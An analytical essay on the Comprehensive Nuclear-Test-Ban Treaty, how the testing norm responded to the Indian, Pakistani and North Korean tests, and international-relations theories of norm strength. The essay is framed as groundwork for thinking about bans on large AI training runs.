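# How the Norm Against Nuclear Testing Absorbed the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean Tests, and What That Suggests for Bans on AI Training Runs

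## The ban on nuclear tests and the states that stayed outside it

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is a 1996 agreement that forbids nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. Almost every state has signed it, but it has never entered into force. Three states have openly tested nuclear weapons since it opened for signature: India and Pakistan in May 1998, and North Korea six times between 2006 and 2017. None of them had signed. All three kept their weapons, and by December 2026 no other state had openly followed them. Most governments still hold to the testing norm, the shared expectation that no state may conduct a nuclear test, whether or not a treaty binds it.

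Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would ban training AI models above a set size. Sooner or later, a state that never agreed to such a ban would become able to break it, roughly as India, Pakistan and North Korea did with the ban on nuclear tests.

### What a test is for

A nuclear test is the deliberate explosion of a nuclear device, usually to find out whether a design works and how powerful it is. According to the *Nuclear Testing Tally*, kept by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, the vast majority of past tests served either to develop weapons or to study their effects. A state that already has nuclear weapons needs tests to improve them. Without testing, it cannot deploy new models fully confident that they will work, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017).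 *Fragile Consensus?* (Horschig 2025), a study of recent tests and threats to test, found that states now use both for political pressure as well as for engineering.

Physicists measure the energy of a nuclear explosion, its yield, in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. Underground explosions with larger yields shake the ground more strongly, so outsiders can estimate the size of an unannounced test.

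The Arms Control Association counts 2,056 nuclear tests by eight states. The United States carried out 1,030 and the Soviet Union 715, together about 85% of the total. India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out eleven in all. The association counts explosions set off at the same moment as one test, so India's five explosions of May 1998 appear as two tests, and the five that Pakistan announced for 28 May appear as one.

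### From a partial ban to a full one

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific gave 23 Japanese fishermen radiation sickness and killed one of them. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, responded by calling for an end to nuclear testing. George Bunn, an American lawyer who had helped negotiate the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, traces the norm back to this episode in *The Status of Norms Against Nuclear Testing* (1999). India was therefore the first government to propose the ban and later one of those that broke it.

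The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a complete ban in the late 1950s. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, Washington and Moscow could not agree in 1962 and 1963 on how many on-site inspections to allow. They settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. France and China stayed out, and the states that joined moved their testing underground.

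The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 added a second partial ban. It recognised as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). Every other member gave up the right to make nuclear weapons, which ruled out testing too, since a state has to build a device before it can test one. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

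The five were still free to test underground, but that changed with the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union declared a moratorium in 1991 and the United States did so in 1992. A moratorium is a state's own declaration that it will not test, and the state can withdraw it. Negotiations on a full ban opened in 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that decides only by consensus. In 1995 the five promised to finish the treaty by the end of 1996, as part of the bargain that made the NPT permanent. China and France kept testing for some months afterwards, to wide condemnation, and then stopped.

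Article I of the CTBT forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). The last four words extend the ban to explosions that a state says are peaceful and therefore not weapon tests, as India said of its first in 1974. The treaty sets no minimum yield. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in his speech *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states agree that the ban covers any explosion with a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. Laboratory experiments that don't reach such a reaction remain legal, as do computer simulations.

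### The 44-state rule and India's refusal

Under Article XIV, the treaty takes effect only when all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These were the members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear reactors at the time. The rule was meant to keep the ban from starting without the states best placed to break it, but it also lets any one of the 44 block the treaty from taking effect.

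India was on the list, and it had three complaints about the draft. The treaty set no timetable for the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm. It let them keep refining their weapons by non-explosive means, which India could not match. And Article XIV made India's membership a condition of the treaty taking effect, which gave every government that wanted the ban a reason to press India to join. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996) records that Prakash Shah, India's ambassador to the United Nations, objected to this implied coercion. Arundhati Ghose, who led the Indian side in Geneva, told the conference that the draft violated India's sovereignty, according to RFE/RL (1996).

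India decided not to join the treaty before Article XIV appeared, according to *Statement Re: Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Gujral, 1996), the foreign minister's account to India's parliament. India announced its decision and withdrew its stations from the planned monitoring network on 26 June, and the clause appeared on 28 June. So Article XIV cannot explain why India first refused the treaty, though Bunn writes that it was in the end India's strongest objection. The clause does help explain why India then tried to stop the text from leaving Geneva, since without it, a treaty India had declined would have placed no demand on India.

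The American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, called India insincere and said it opposed the ban to keep its nuclear option. India's tests twenty months later make that hard to dismiss. But a different government ordered them, and many non-aligned countries shared India's demand for a disarmament timetable.

With consensus blocked, Australia took the text to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Its ambassador, Richard Butler, argued that India was entitled to its view but not to stop others from acting on theirs. In the United Nations' *General Assembly Official Records, Fiftieth Session, 123rd plenary meeting* (1996), he lists 126 sponsors and notes that every state that had conducted nuclear explosions accepted the text except India. China backed the treaty but regretted that it had been taken to the Assembly and did not want this to become a precedent. The United Nations'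 *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996) records that the Assembly adopted the text on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against.

India also objected to how the treaty was adopted. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996), Ghose asked the next day how any future issue could be negotiated in good faith if states that disliked a consensus rule could go elsewhere. India came to refer regularly to the CTBT as "an unequal treaty", and the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) judged India's refusal the main obstacle to its entry into force.

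Pakistan did not sign because of India. It had hinted that it might, but on 9 September its ambassador, Munir Akram, told the Assembly that it could not sign while India kept its nuclear option. He warned that any nuclear escalation in the region would find "a matching response" (Inter Press Service, 1996). Pakistan then voted for the treaty but did not sign it. North Korea, also among the 44, did not sign either.

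### Monitoring while the treaty waits

In November 1996, before the 44 required states had all ratified the treaty, the signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna to build and run an International Monitoring System that would check compliance with the ban. The commission is usually known as the CTBTO, after the organisation it is preparing. By July 2026, 307 of the planned 337 facilities had been certified, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026).

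The system combines four technologies. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also test for radioactive gases. Analysts can use a seismic record to locate an underground explosion and estimate its size within hours, but a large charge of ordinary explosives can produce a similar record. Radioactive traces can show whether the explosion was nuclear, if some of the material leaks out and the wind carries it to a station.

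The data go to a centre in Vienna, where analysts process them and send the results to the signatories. The CTBTO (2026) describes a programme meant to give every signatory the capacity to analyse the data itself. Small states without large intelligence services therefore have access to the evidence, and do not have to take Washington's or Moscow's word that a test took place when deciding whether to condemn it.

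The system has no inspectors, because the treaty allows short-notice inspections on the ground only once it is in force. Kimball concedes that very low-yield explosions might escape detection, and that the stations may be unable to tell a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake. In 2026, for example, the United States accused China of conducting a very small test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, and the seismic data are inconclusive. Explosions as large as those a new nuclear state needs to prove a weapon are easier to detect, and the stations picked up all six of North Korea's tests.

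### What kind of rule the ban is, and whom it divides

The CTBT is an event ban, which prohibits a particular act but does not limit what a state may own. Checking compliance therefore means finding out whether the act took place, rather than counting a state's weapons as one would to check a ceiling on arsenals.

A state with thousands of warheads can therefore comply fully with the CTBT. This is much of what India meant when it called the treaty unequal. India had carried out one test explosion, while the United States had learned what it needed from more than a thousand before it stopped.

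The difference is also between two groups of states. First-tier states are the leading possessors of a technology. For nuclear weapons, these are the five states that the NPT recognises. Second-tier states acquire the technology later and on a smaller scale; here they are India, Pakistan and North Korea. The labels describe capability and have no legal standing. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred developing countries, declined at their September 1998 meeting to grant India and Pakistan even second-tier status as nuclear-weapon states. Israel fits neither group well. Most experts believe it has nuclear weapons, but it has never acknowledged them or openly tested one.

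### Three kinds of norm

The CTBT was not in force in 1998, so any duty not to test had to come from another source. A few months after the South Asian tests, Bunn examined three kinds of norm as possible sources and found that each covered a different set of states.

Treaties bind the states that have consented to them. In 1998 the relevant treaty was the NPT, which by Bunn's count barred 181 countries from testing. North Korea was a member at the time and only later announced that it was leaving.

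Customary law arises from what states generally do because they believe they must. One customary rule bars a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it from acting against the treaty's "object and purpose", unless the state has made clear that it no longer intends to join. Since a test would defeat the purpose of a test ban, Bunn concluded that this rule bound the five nuclear-weapon states and Israel, all of which had signed the CTBT and two of which, Britain and France, had also ratified it. The duty is binding, but a state can easily end it by announcing that it will not join. President Reagan observed the limits of SALT II, an unratified missile treaty with the Soviet Union, for several years, then announced that the United States would not join and was no longer bound by them.

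That left India and Pakistan, which had neither joined the NPT nor signed the CTBT. For them Bunn relied on the idea of a politically binding commitment, which has no legal force but which a state is expected to honour in good faith. The usual example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West declaration on security and human rights in Europe. Breaking such a commitment invites a political response, such as condemnation or sanctions. Bunn inferred India's and Pakistan's commitment from their conduct. India had condemned other countries' tests since 1954, both had voted for a General Assembly resolution against testing in 1962, and neither had tested a declared weapon before 1998.

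This is the loosest of the three categories, and Bunn had an interest in finding that it applied because he wanted the Senate to approve the CTBT. Part of his evidence is the condemnation that followed the tests, including Security Council Resolution 1172, so he is using the penalty for breaking the rule as evidence that the rule existed. The votes and speeches from before 1998 are better evidence, because India and Pakistan made them when they had nothing to defend.

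### The position in late 2026

Tonga's ratification on 7 July 2026 brought the CTBT to 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, by the CTBTO's count. Sources that give 187 and 178 predate it. Of the 44 states whose ratification the treaty requires, 35 have ratified. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists the other nine: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Seven of these have nuclear weapons. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the US Senate has never approved it.

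The test dates and totals below come from the Arms Control Association's tally.

| State | Tests | Last acknowledged test | CTBT status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 23 September 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | 715 | 24 October 1990 | Signed; ratification withdrawn |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 26 November 1991 | Ratified |
| France | 210 | 27 January 1996 | Ratified |
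| China | 45 | 29 July 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| India | 3 | 13 May 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | 30 May 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 6 | 3 September 2017 | Not signed |
| Israel | None acknowledged | None | Signed, not ratified |

The tally includes only tests that governments or international organisations have announced or reported. It leaves out a suspected explosion over the South Atlantic in 1979, which many independent experts attribute to Israel with South African help, and the very small tests that the United States accuses Russia and China of conducting, which both deny. By this count, no state has tested for more than nine years, although in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

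## What it means for a norm to absorb a violation

What states said and did when somebody broke the rule is better evidence of the testing norm's strength than nine years without an acknowledged nuclear test. Governments may have refrained during those years because they regard testing as forbidden, or simply because they had no use for a test, so the absence of tests does not by itself show that the norm is strong.

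A norm absorbs a violation when a state breaks it and most states still treat it as binding, meaning that they follow the rule themselves and object to the violation. A norm erodes when fewer states treat it as binding than before, because some copy the violator or no longer object. It merely survives when no state copies the violator but none objects either, so the episode doesn't show whether states would defend the rule. A violation strengthens a norm when it prompts states to write better rules, build better means of enforcing them, or join in greater numbers.

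Countries can respond to a violation in different ways. After India's first nuclear explosion in 1974, the main suppliers of nuclear technology tightened their export rules, while Pakistan worked on its own bomb.

Scholars of international relations have not agreed on how to measure a norm's strength. *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations* (2021) proposes measuring it by how widely states agree with the principle and how far they have written it into institutions. A later review, *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), found that assessments still vary widely and often lead to competing conclusions. The closest term to absorption is "resilience", which Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, define as a norm's ability to recover or stay viable after states challenge or disobey it. They warn against judging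 a norm by compliance alone, since compliance rises and falls over time and a norm can outlast much disobedience.

### When a breach confirms the rule

In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, decided *Nicaragua v. United States*. Nicaragua had sued over the mining of its harbours and American support for armed rebels. A reservation in the United States' acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction kept the judges from applying the UN Charter, so they had to work out what customary law forbade. Because states use force against one another, the judges had to explain how a custom against it could exist.

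In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a customary rule can exist without perfect compliance, as long as states generally follow it and generally treat departures from it as breaches, not as signs of a new rule. The court added that a state confirms the rule when it defends its conduct by citing an exception within it, whether or not the exception really applies. Similarly, a driver who tells the police that he was speeding to get to hospital accepts that there is a speed limit, even if his excuse is false.

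The Court also described the opposite case, in which a state claims a new right or an unprecedented exception. If other states share the claim in principle, the customary rule may change. The Court found no such claim in the case before it. American officials had given political reasons for intervening in other countries, such as a government's ideology or its level of armaments, but their legal defence was collective self-defence, an exception the rule against force already contained.

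The judgment concerns customary law, which by Bunn's account did not bind India or Pakistan in 1998. Its method, which looks at what other states call the act and how the violator defends it, can still help with a looser norm. The method fits badly with one defence. A state may say that it never accepted the rule and so has broken nothing, which neither pleads an exception nor proposes a new right for everyone. The rule stays intact for the states that did accept it, but the violator has denied that it applies to all states.

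Somebody also has to decide that a breach took place. Lesch (2023) argues in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* that international institutions make many of these decisions, and that their rulings shape the rule itself. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the UN Committee against Torture found that interrogation methods used by Israel and the United States violated the ban on torture. In 2008, after disputes with both governments, it published a general comment reaffirming that the ban allows no exceptions. The CTBTO has no comparable role, so governments decide what to call the event, either on their own or through the UN Security Council.

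### The argument that violations can improve a regime

Smetana and O'Mahoney (2021), in *NPT as an antifragile system*, point out that the treaty has survived repeated predictions of its collapse, losing only one member, North Korea, in fifty years. Much of the writing on the NPT nonetheless treats each violation as weakening it further. They borrow the term "antifragile" from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who uses it for systems that improve after a shock, as a muscle does with exercise, rather than merely withstanding it as a resilient system does. From the sociologists Émile Durkheim and Kai Erikson they take the idea that a community reaffirms its rules, and learns where their limits lie, by condemning the people who break them.

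The underlying reason is that nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every way around it, and a violation exposes a gap that members can then close. Smetana and O'Mahoney look for four responses:

- Members condemn or punish the violator together, which restates the rule.
- They draw closer to one another and mark themselves off more sharply from outsiders.
- They settle what the rule means in a situation that had been unclear.
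- They create new rules, procedures or institutions to prevent the next attempt.

A regime can do all of this and still end up worse off, so they also judge how well it adapted. It has adapted well if the new features serve its original goals or if it gains members, and badly if it settles for less ambitious goals or loses members.

Smetana and O'Mahoney argue that a regime can take only so much stress at once and needs time between shocks to recover and adjust. They do not quantify either limit, which makes the thesis hard to refute, because a defender could always say that a regime collapsed because the stress was too great or too frequent. They also say that members must be able and willing to punish violations. They expect their findings to apply mainly to low-status states and outsiders, since a violation by one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states would be more likely to cause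 a rupture.

### India's "peaceful" explosion of 1974

India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. Its Atomic Energy Commission called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion experiment" and said India had no intention of making nuclear weapons. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada agreed in 1955 to build. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified American documents, describes the safeguards on the reactor as lax.

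India had not joined the NPT and had broken no treaty, but it described its test as peaceful, which in the Court's terms was a claim to an exception. That description is evidence that India recognised a rule. The NPT distinguished peaceful from military uses of nuclear energy, and the United States had promoted peaceful explosions through its own programme, Operation Plowshare. Smetana and O'Mahoney conclude from the care India took with this description that it believed a norm already existed.

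Britain, Canada, Japan, Sweden, the Netherlands, Australia and Pakistan openly criticised India for its test, but many governments said nothing or avoided taking a position. Yugoslavia congratulated India, as did the head of the French atomic energy commission, though France later withdrew his telegram. The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, told his department not to issue a strong statement.

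The material response was larger, and it took years to build up. Canada immediately cut off all nuclear assistance to India, which it did not resume until 2010, and suspended other aid except food. The United States had routinely exported fuel for India's Tarapur power station, but Congress began voting on whether to block shipments. In 1978 the House of Representatives defeated a bill to block one by 227 votes to 181, and in 1980 the Senate let another through by 48 to 46.

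Suppliers also changed what they would sell, and to whom. Before 1974 they had regarded enrichment, which can turn uranium into bomb material, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, as peaceful activities open to any NPT member under inspection. Afterwards they came to agree that restricting both was legitimate. France stopped exporting reprocessing plants in 1976, and West Germany did so in 1977. From December 1976 Canada would supply non-nuclear-weapon states only if they had joined the NPT or accepted "full-scope safeguards", international inspection of their whole nuclear programme. American laws of 1976, 1977 and 1978 cut aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology and required full-scope safeguards from those that wanted American nuclear help.

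This made NPT membership more valuable. Canada explicitly required Italy to ratify the treaty before it would supply uranium, and South Korea to ratify before it would supply reactors. The United States led Italy and Japan to believe that their fuel supplies also depended on ratification. Italy and South Korea ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

The most durable result was the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporting states coordinate their rules. Kissinger said little in public but was central to starting the group, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The same documents show that the early guidelines were modest because the group needed France, which was then outside the NPT, and settled on what France would accept. The group did not agree to require full-scope safeguards for exports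 to all non-nuclear-weapon states until the early 1990s, after inspectors had uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member.

Smetana and O'Mahoney have a good case by their own standard, because the NPT gained members and the new controls served the treaty's original purpose. They also argue, usefully, that if trade in enrichment and reprocessing had kept growing, more states could have responded to the next new nuclear power with an explosion of their own.

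But the controls did not stop Pakistan. American officials had predicted that it would react to India's test, and documents published by the National Security Archive show that by the mid-1970s intelligence reports described an active Pakistani weapons programme. The controls also did not restrain testing itself. India's 1974 test had violated the expectation that no new states would acquire nuclear explosives. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states went on testing, and the peaceful-explosion excuse stayed available until the drafters of the CTBT ruled it out in 1996. Export controls also reduce the number of states that can test, whatever those states think of the norm, so if few states followed India, the reason may have been a lack of plutonium.

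### The argument that each breach does damage

A norm is arguably strongest when nobody thinks about breaking it. Once governments debate whether they may test, testing has become an option, and it remains one even if they decide against it. McKeown, who studied the torture ban after American interrogators violated it in the "war on terror", drew this conclusion. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2013) quotes his view that a publicly challenged norm always loses some salience, even when its defenders recover most of what it lost.

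Drawing on six case studies, Panke and Petersohn (2016) found in *Norm challenges and norm death* that challenges to a norm are more likely to succeed when the challengers are stronger than the defenders. When a challenge succeeds, states reinterpret the norm to cover less if it is vague and its surroundings are stable. If it is precise and its surroundings are changing, they cannot reinterpret it, so they abandon it.

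The CTBT bans nuclear explosions of any size, which is about as precise as a rule can be. On this account it should hold up well against weak challengers such as India, Pakistan and North Korea, but badly against a strong one, because there is no looser reading to fall back on. Fazal and Gunitsky, in *How Norms Die*, similarly distinguish two ways a norm can die: slowly, as small infractions at its edges go unpunished and add up, or quickly, when powerful states stop regarding it as legitimate. Tests by second-tier states carry more risk of slow death, while a test by the United States or Russia would risk a quick one. Vieluf (2025), in *Nuclear norms under pressure*, applies the idea of accumulation to the testing norm, arguing that a single violation could unravel the whole set of nuclear norms if it became part of a wider pattern. She counts Russia's withdrawal of its CTBT ratification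 and the upkeep of old test sites as part of the erosion already under way.

Percy and Sandholtz reply that norms almost never die. They re-examined four that were supposedly dead or dying: the norms against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the norm of declaring war. They found that states had modified or replaced these norms, or that the norms had become obsolete. Part of the dispute is over the word "die", which they use to mean ceasing to exist in any form. If governments replaced the ban on all tests with a ban on large ones, Percy and Sandholtz could count that as modification, while most supporters of the CTBT would call it defeat.

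Deitelhoff and Zimmermann offer a more practical test based on what states are arguing about. States may dispute how a norm applies to a particular case, which often strengthens the norm by making the rule clearer. Or they may dispute its validity, meaning whether anyone should be bound by it at all. A norm is stable as long as states still describe breaches as breaches and compliance stays fairly high. It is eroding when breaches become common and nobody calls them breaches any more. In *International Norm Disputes*, a later book covering six norms, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) again found that norms tend to weaken when challengers attack their core claims, and tend to stay robust when the dispute concerns only their application and does not become permanent. The relative power of the challengers mattered in the two historical cases, privateering and the slave trade. In the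 four modern cases, disputes moved from application to validity because states thought the institutions in charge were acting unfairly.

India's 1996 complaints about the treaty's terms and how it was adopted were of this kind. If the finding holds for nuclear testing, those complaints could weaken the norm even without another Indian test.

### Five signs of absorption

These arguments yield five things that an outsider can check after a violation.

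| Sign | Points to absorption | Points to erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Joint condemnation | Most states, including the violator's friends, call the act a breach | Silence, congratulations, or a split between allies and rivals |
| An excuse that accepts the rule | The violator pleads an exception, or denies the act | The violator claims a general right to test, and others agree |
| No imitators | States that could test do not | Another state tests and cites the precedent |
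| Return to restraint | The violator stops, and commits itself to stopping | The violator tests whenever it finds this useful |
| New members or machinery | States join, pay for monitoring or tighten controls | States withdraw, cut funds or loosen the rules |

Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. Condemnation is easy, so it counts for more when a government loses trade or damages an alliance by condemning the violator. Condemnation also distinguishes absorption from survival, in which nobody copies the violator but nobody objects. Absorption doesn't require new members or machinery, but they are evidence that the violation strengthened the norm.

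India's 1974 explosion is a mixed case, but on balance the non-proliferation norm absorbed it. Only some states condemned the test, though India implicitly accepted the rule by claiming that the explosion was peaceful. No other state openly carried out a first nuclear explosion for the next 24 years, although Pakistan was preparing for one. India also held off testing again during that period, but it kept the option open and made no binding promise. Substantial new controls on nuclear trade strengthened the norm, but the explosion also made Pakistan more determined to violate it.

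### A rule that nobody wants to break

A norm can show almost every sign of having absorbed a violation even if it has restrained nobody. Suppose that in 1996 the world had banned the use of elephants in battle, and that some government then sent a few to the front. Other states would condemn it, since they would give up nothing by doing so. The government might say that the animals had only carried baggage, an excuse that accepts the rule. No other state would copy it, and it would soon send the elephants home because they were useless against artillery. A few states that had not yet ratified the ban might now do so. The only sign missing would be an expensive monitoring system, because no government would pay for a worldwide network to detect elephants.

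The ban on commercial whaling shows the same problem. The International Whaling Commission adopted it in 1982. By the time Deitelhoff and Zimmermann wrote in 2013, Japan, Norway, Iceland and several Caribbean and African states were disputing its validity, and breaches drew less criticism than before. Yet whaling had not risen dramatically. Norway and Iceland together took 516 minke whales in 2012 under their objections to the ban. People in the whaling countries were eating less whale meat, and whaling no longer mattered much economically. The number of whales caught therefore made the norm look stronger than it was.

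The testing norm differs most clearly from the elephant ban in its monitoring, since governments have paid for a worldwide network. But the treaty provided for that network in 1996, before any of the tests the norm is supposed to have absorbed, so the network is better evidence that states take testing seriously than of how they respond to violations.

Two supporters of the norm explain the lack of tests in ways that are hard to combine. An article in The Strategist attributes it to what the lawyer Thomas Franck called "compliance pull", the moral authority that leads states to obey a rule even without a treaty in force. It gives India's moratorium since 1998 as an example. Vieluf writes that technology has made testing obsolete, so any new test would be a purely political act. If she is right, states need little moral authority to hold them back. Her claim is most plausible for countries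 with decades of test data and advanced computer simulations, and much less so for a state with a new and unproven design.

The absence of imitators and the violators' return to restraint are therefore evidence for the norm only where a state could have tested, stood to gain from it and still held back. The world's reaction to the violators doesn't show whether any state has been in that position since 1998. Establishing that requires separate evidence about the demand for tests.

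## The Indian and Pakistani tests of May 1998 and whether they broke a rule

In March 1998 the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party that had long wanted India to test nuclear weapons, formed a coalition government. In its programme of 18 April, the coalition said it would "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". That month, Indian leaders reportedly assured visiting American officials that no change in nuclear policy was imminent. On 11 May India announced that it had exploded three nuclear devices at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, and on 13 May it announced two more.

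The tests appear to have taken American intelligence agencies completely by surprise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, a November 1998 briefing for American legislators. The assurances may explain part of the surprise, though the BJP had put its intentions in writing. The surprise meant Washington lost a chance to intervene. In late 1995, an earlier Indian government had reportedly backed away from a test under strong American pressure.

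The United States had two weeks to persuade Pakistan not to test. President Clinton sent his deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott, to Islamabad, and observers expected him to offer a settlement over F-16 fighters that the United States had failed to deliver. Pakistan tested anyway, announcing five explosions on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May. "We have settled the account of the nuclear blasts by India," said its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif. The speed of the response suggests that Pakistan had been preparing for a long time.

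### Announced yields and seismic estimates

India said the three devices it tested on 11 May were a hydrogen bomb of 43 kilotons, a fission bomb of 12 kilotons and a small device of 0.2 kilotons. Seismologists abroad estimated a much smaller total yield, and their estimates for Pakistan's tests were also well below what Pakistan had announced.

| Date | Announced devices | Announced total yield | Outside estimates |
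|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May (India) | 3 | 55 kilotons | 9 to 25 kilotons |
| 13 May (India) | 2 | 0.8 kilotons | No signal; at most 0.3 kilotons |
| 28 May (Pakistan) | 5 | 40 to 45 kilotons | 9 to 12 kilotons |
| 30 May (Pakistan) | 1 | 15 to 18 kilotons | 4 to 6 kilotons |

Pakistan's announced totals come from Samar Mobarik Mand, the scientist who ran its tests. The outside estimates for Pakistan come from Terry Wallace, an American seismologist. Nobody abroad could confirm the number of devices, because explosions set off together produce a single signal. American intelligence officials thought Pakistan had probably fired two devices on 28 May.

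Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield by comparing the magnitude of its seismic signal with those of explosions of known size. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) puts the signal of 11 May at magnitude 5.2, which corresponds to about 12 kilotons at American, Russian, French and Chinese test sites. The paper gives a range of 5 to 25 kilotons because nobody had calibrated the relation between magnitude and yield for the rock at Pokhran.

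India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the country's main nuclear laboratory, defended a figure of about 58 kilotons. In *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran* (Sikka, Roy and colleagues 1998), its scientists compared the new signal with that of India's 1974 explosion at the same site. The difference in magnitude between two explosions, Δm, depends on the ratio of their yields, Y:

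Δm = C × log₁₀(Y₁₉₉₈ / Y₁₉₇₄), where C is between 0.75 and 0.8

They first adjusted the 1998 magnitudes upwards because, in their view, the seismic waves from the two larger devices had partly cancelled out. The devices lay about a kilometre apart on an east–west line, so the two sets of waves would have reached most stations slightly out of step. After the adjustment, they found a magnitude difference of 0.5 between the 1998 and 1974 tests, which makes the 1998 explosions about 4.45 times as powerful as the 1974 one. Taking the 1974 yield as 12 to 13 kilotons, they put the 1998 yield at 53 to 58 kilotons.

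Van der Vink and colleagues rejected the idea of cancellation, because stations in many directions had recorded the signal over a broad range of wave periods. They estimated that the 1998 total was about twice the 1974 yield, which they put at about 5 kilotons, so the 1998 total would be about 10. Even doubling India's own figure for 1974 gives only about 24 kilotons.

The Indian scientists were defending their own laboratory's work, but their warning about calibration deserves some weight. They point out that some American seismologists once estimated Soviet tests at 300 to 500 kilotons by assuming that Soviet rock behaved like Nevada's, and that joint experiments later supported a figure near 150. Physics Today (1998) also quoted a British verification specialist who found the readings fairly consistent with India's claims, though ambiguous. Still, most outside estimates fell well below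 half the announced yield. Indian scientists later argued among themselves over a separate question, whether the hydrogen bomb had worked as designed.

The tests of 13 May left no seismic trace that anyone has found. The nearest station in the official monitoring network was 2,800 kilometres away in Tibet, according to Physics World's *fallout from nuclear tests continues*. But a research station at Nilore in Pakistan, only 750 kilometres from Pokhran, was recording at the time and detected nothing. Van der Vink and colleagues calculated that Nilore should have detected an explosion as small as about 0.01 kilotons, or 0.1 on generous assumptions about the ground. India later said that it had fired the devices in a sand dune, which would have muffled them. Sikka and colleagues argued that the detection limit was actually between 0.1 and 1 kiloton, close to the announced yields. However, they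 based this limit on their own figure for 11 May, so any doubts about that figure also apply to the limit.

Barker and colleagues concluded that India had detonated three devices, not five (*India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests*, Physics World, 1998). The only evidence for the two explosions of 13 May is therefore India's own claim.

American opponents of the CTBT cited the missing signal as evidence that states could test undetected. The dozen specialists *Science* consulted disagreed and said the network should easily have detected an explosion as large as India claimed. The network had detected the other three rounds of tests without difficulty.

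Neither government tried to hide its tests after the fact. Both wanted credit for them, and apparently for larger ones than they had carried out. Other governments could therefore respond within days, without first establishing who had done what. Those facts can be hard to establish. In August 1997 the United States accused Russia of a probable nuclear test that turned out to be an earthquake under the Kara Sea.

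### How the two governments justified the tests

India defended the tests most fully in a paper that the government laid before parliament on 27 May, reprinted in *After the Tests* (Haass and Halperin 1998). The paper gave several justifications, which differ in how they treat the testing norm.

One of India's stated reasons was security. The paper cited the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles in India's neighbourhood. In a letter to Clinton on 12 May, the prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, had alluded to China and Pakistan. After Pakistan's tests, he told reporters that Pakistan had forced India onto the path of nuclear deterrence, although India had tested first. Many analysts thought domestic politics better explained the timing, since the tests were popular and the coalition was weak.

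The Indian government also argued that the rules were unfair. It said that India could not accept "an arbitrary division between nuclear haves and have-nots", and that every country had a sovereign right to judge its supreme national interests. India had called for a halt to testing in 1954, when there had been fewer than 65 tests. The CTBT came more than 2,000 tests later and, in the government's view, did nothing for disarmament.

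The Indian government said that India had violated no international agreement. It then announced a voluntary moratorium on testing, said it was willing to make this a legal commitment, and argued that India already met the basic obligation of the CTBT.

Pakistan's case was simpler. Sharif said on 28 May that India had forced Pakistan to act, that Pakistan had to restore the strategic balance, and that its weapons were for self-defence. He said Pakistan still supported non-proliferation but would re-evaluate how far the existing rules applied to a nuclear-armed South Asia.

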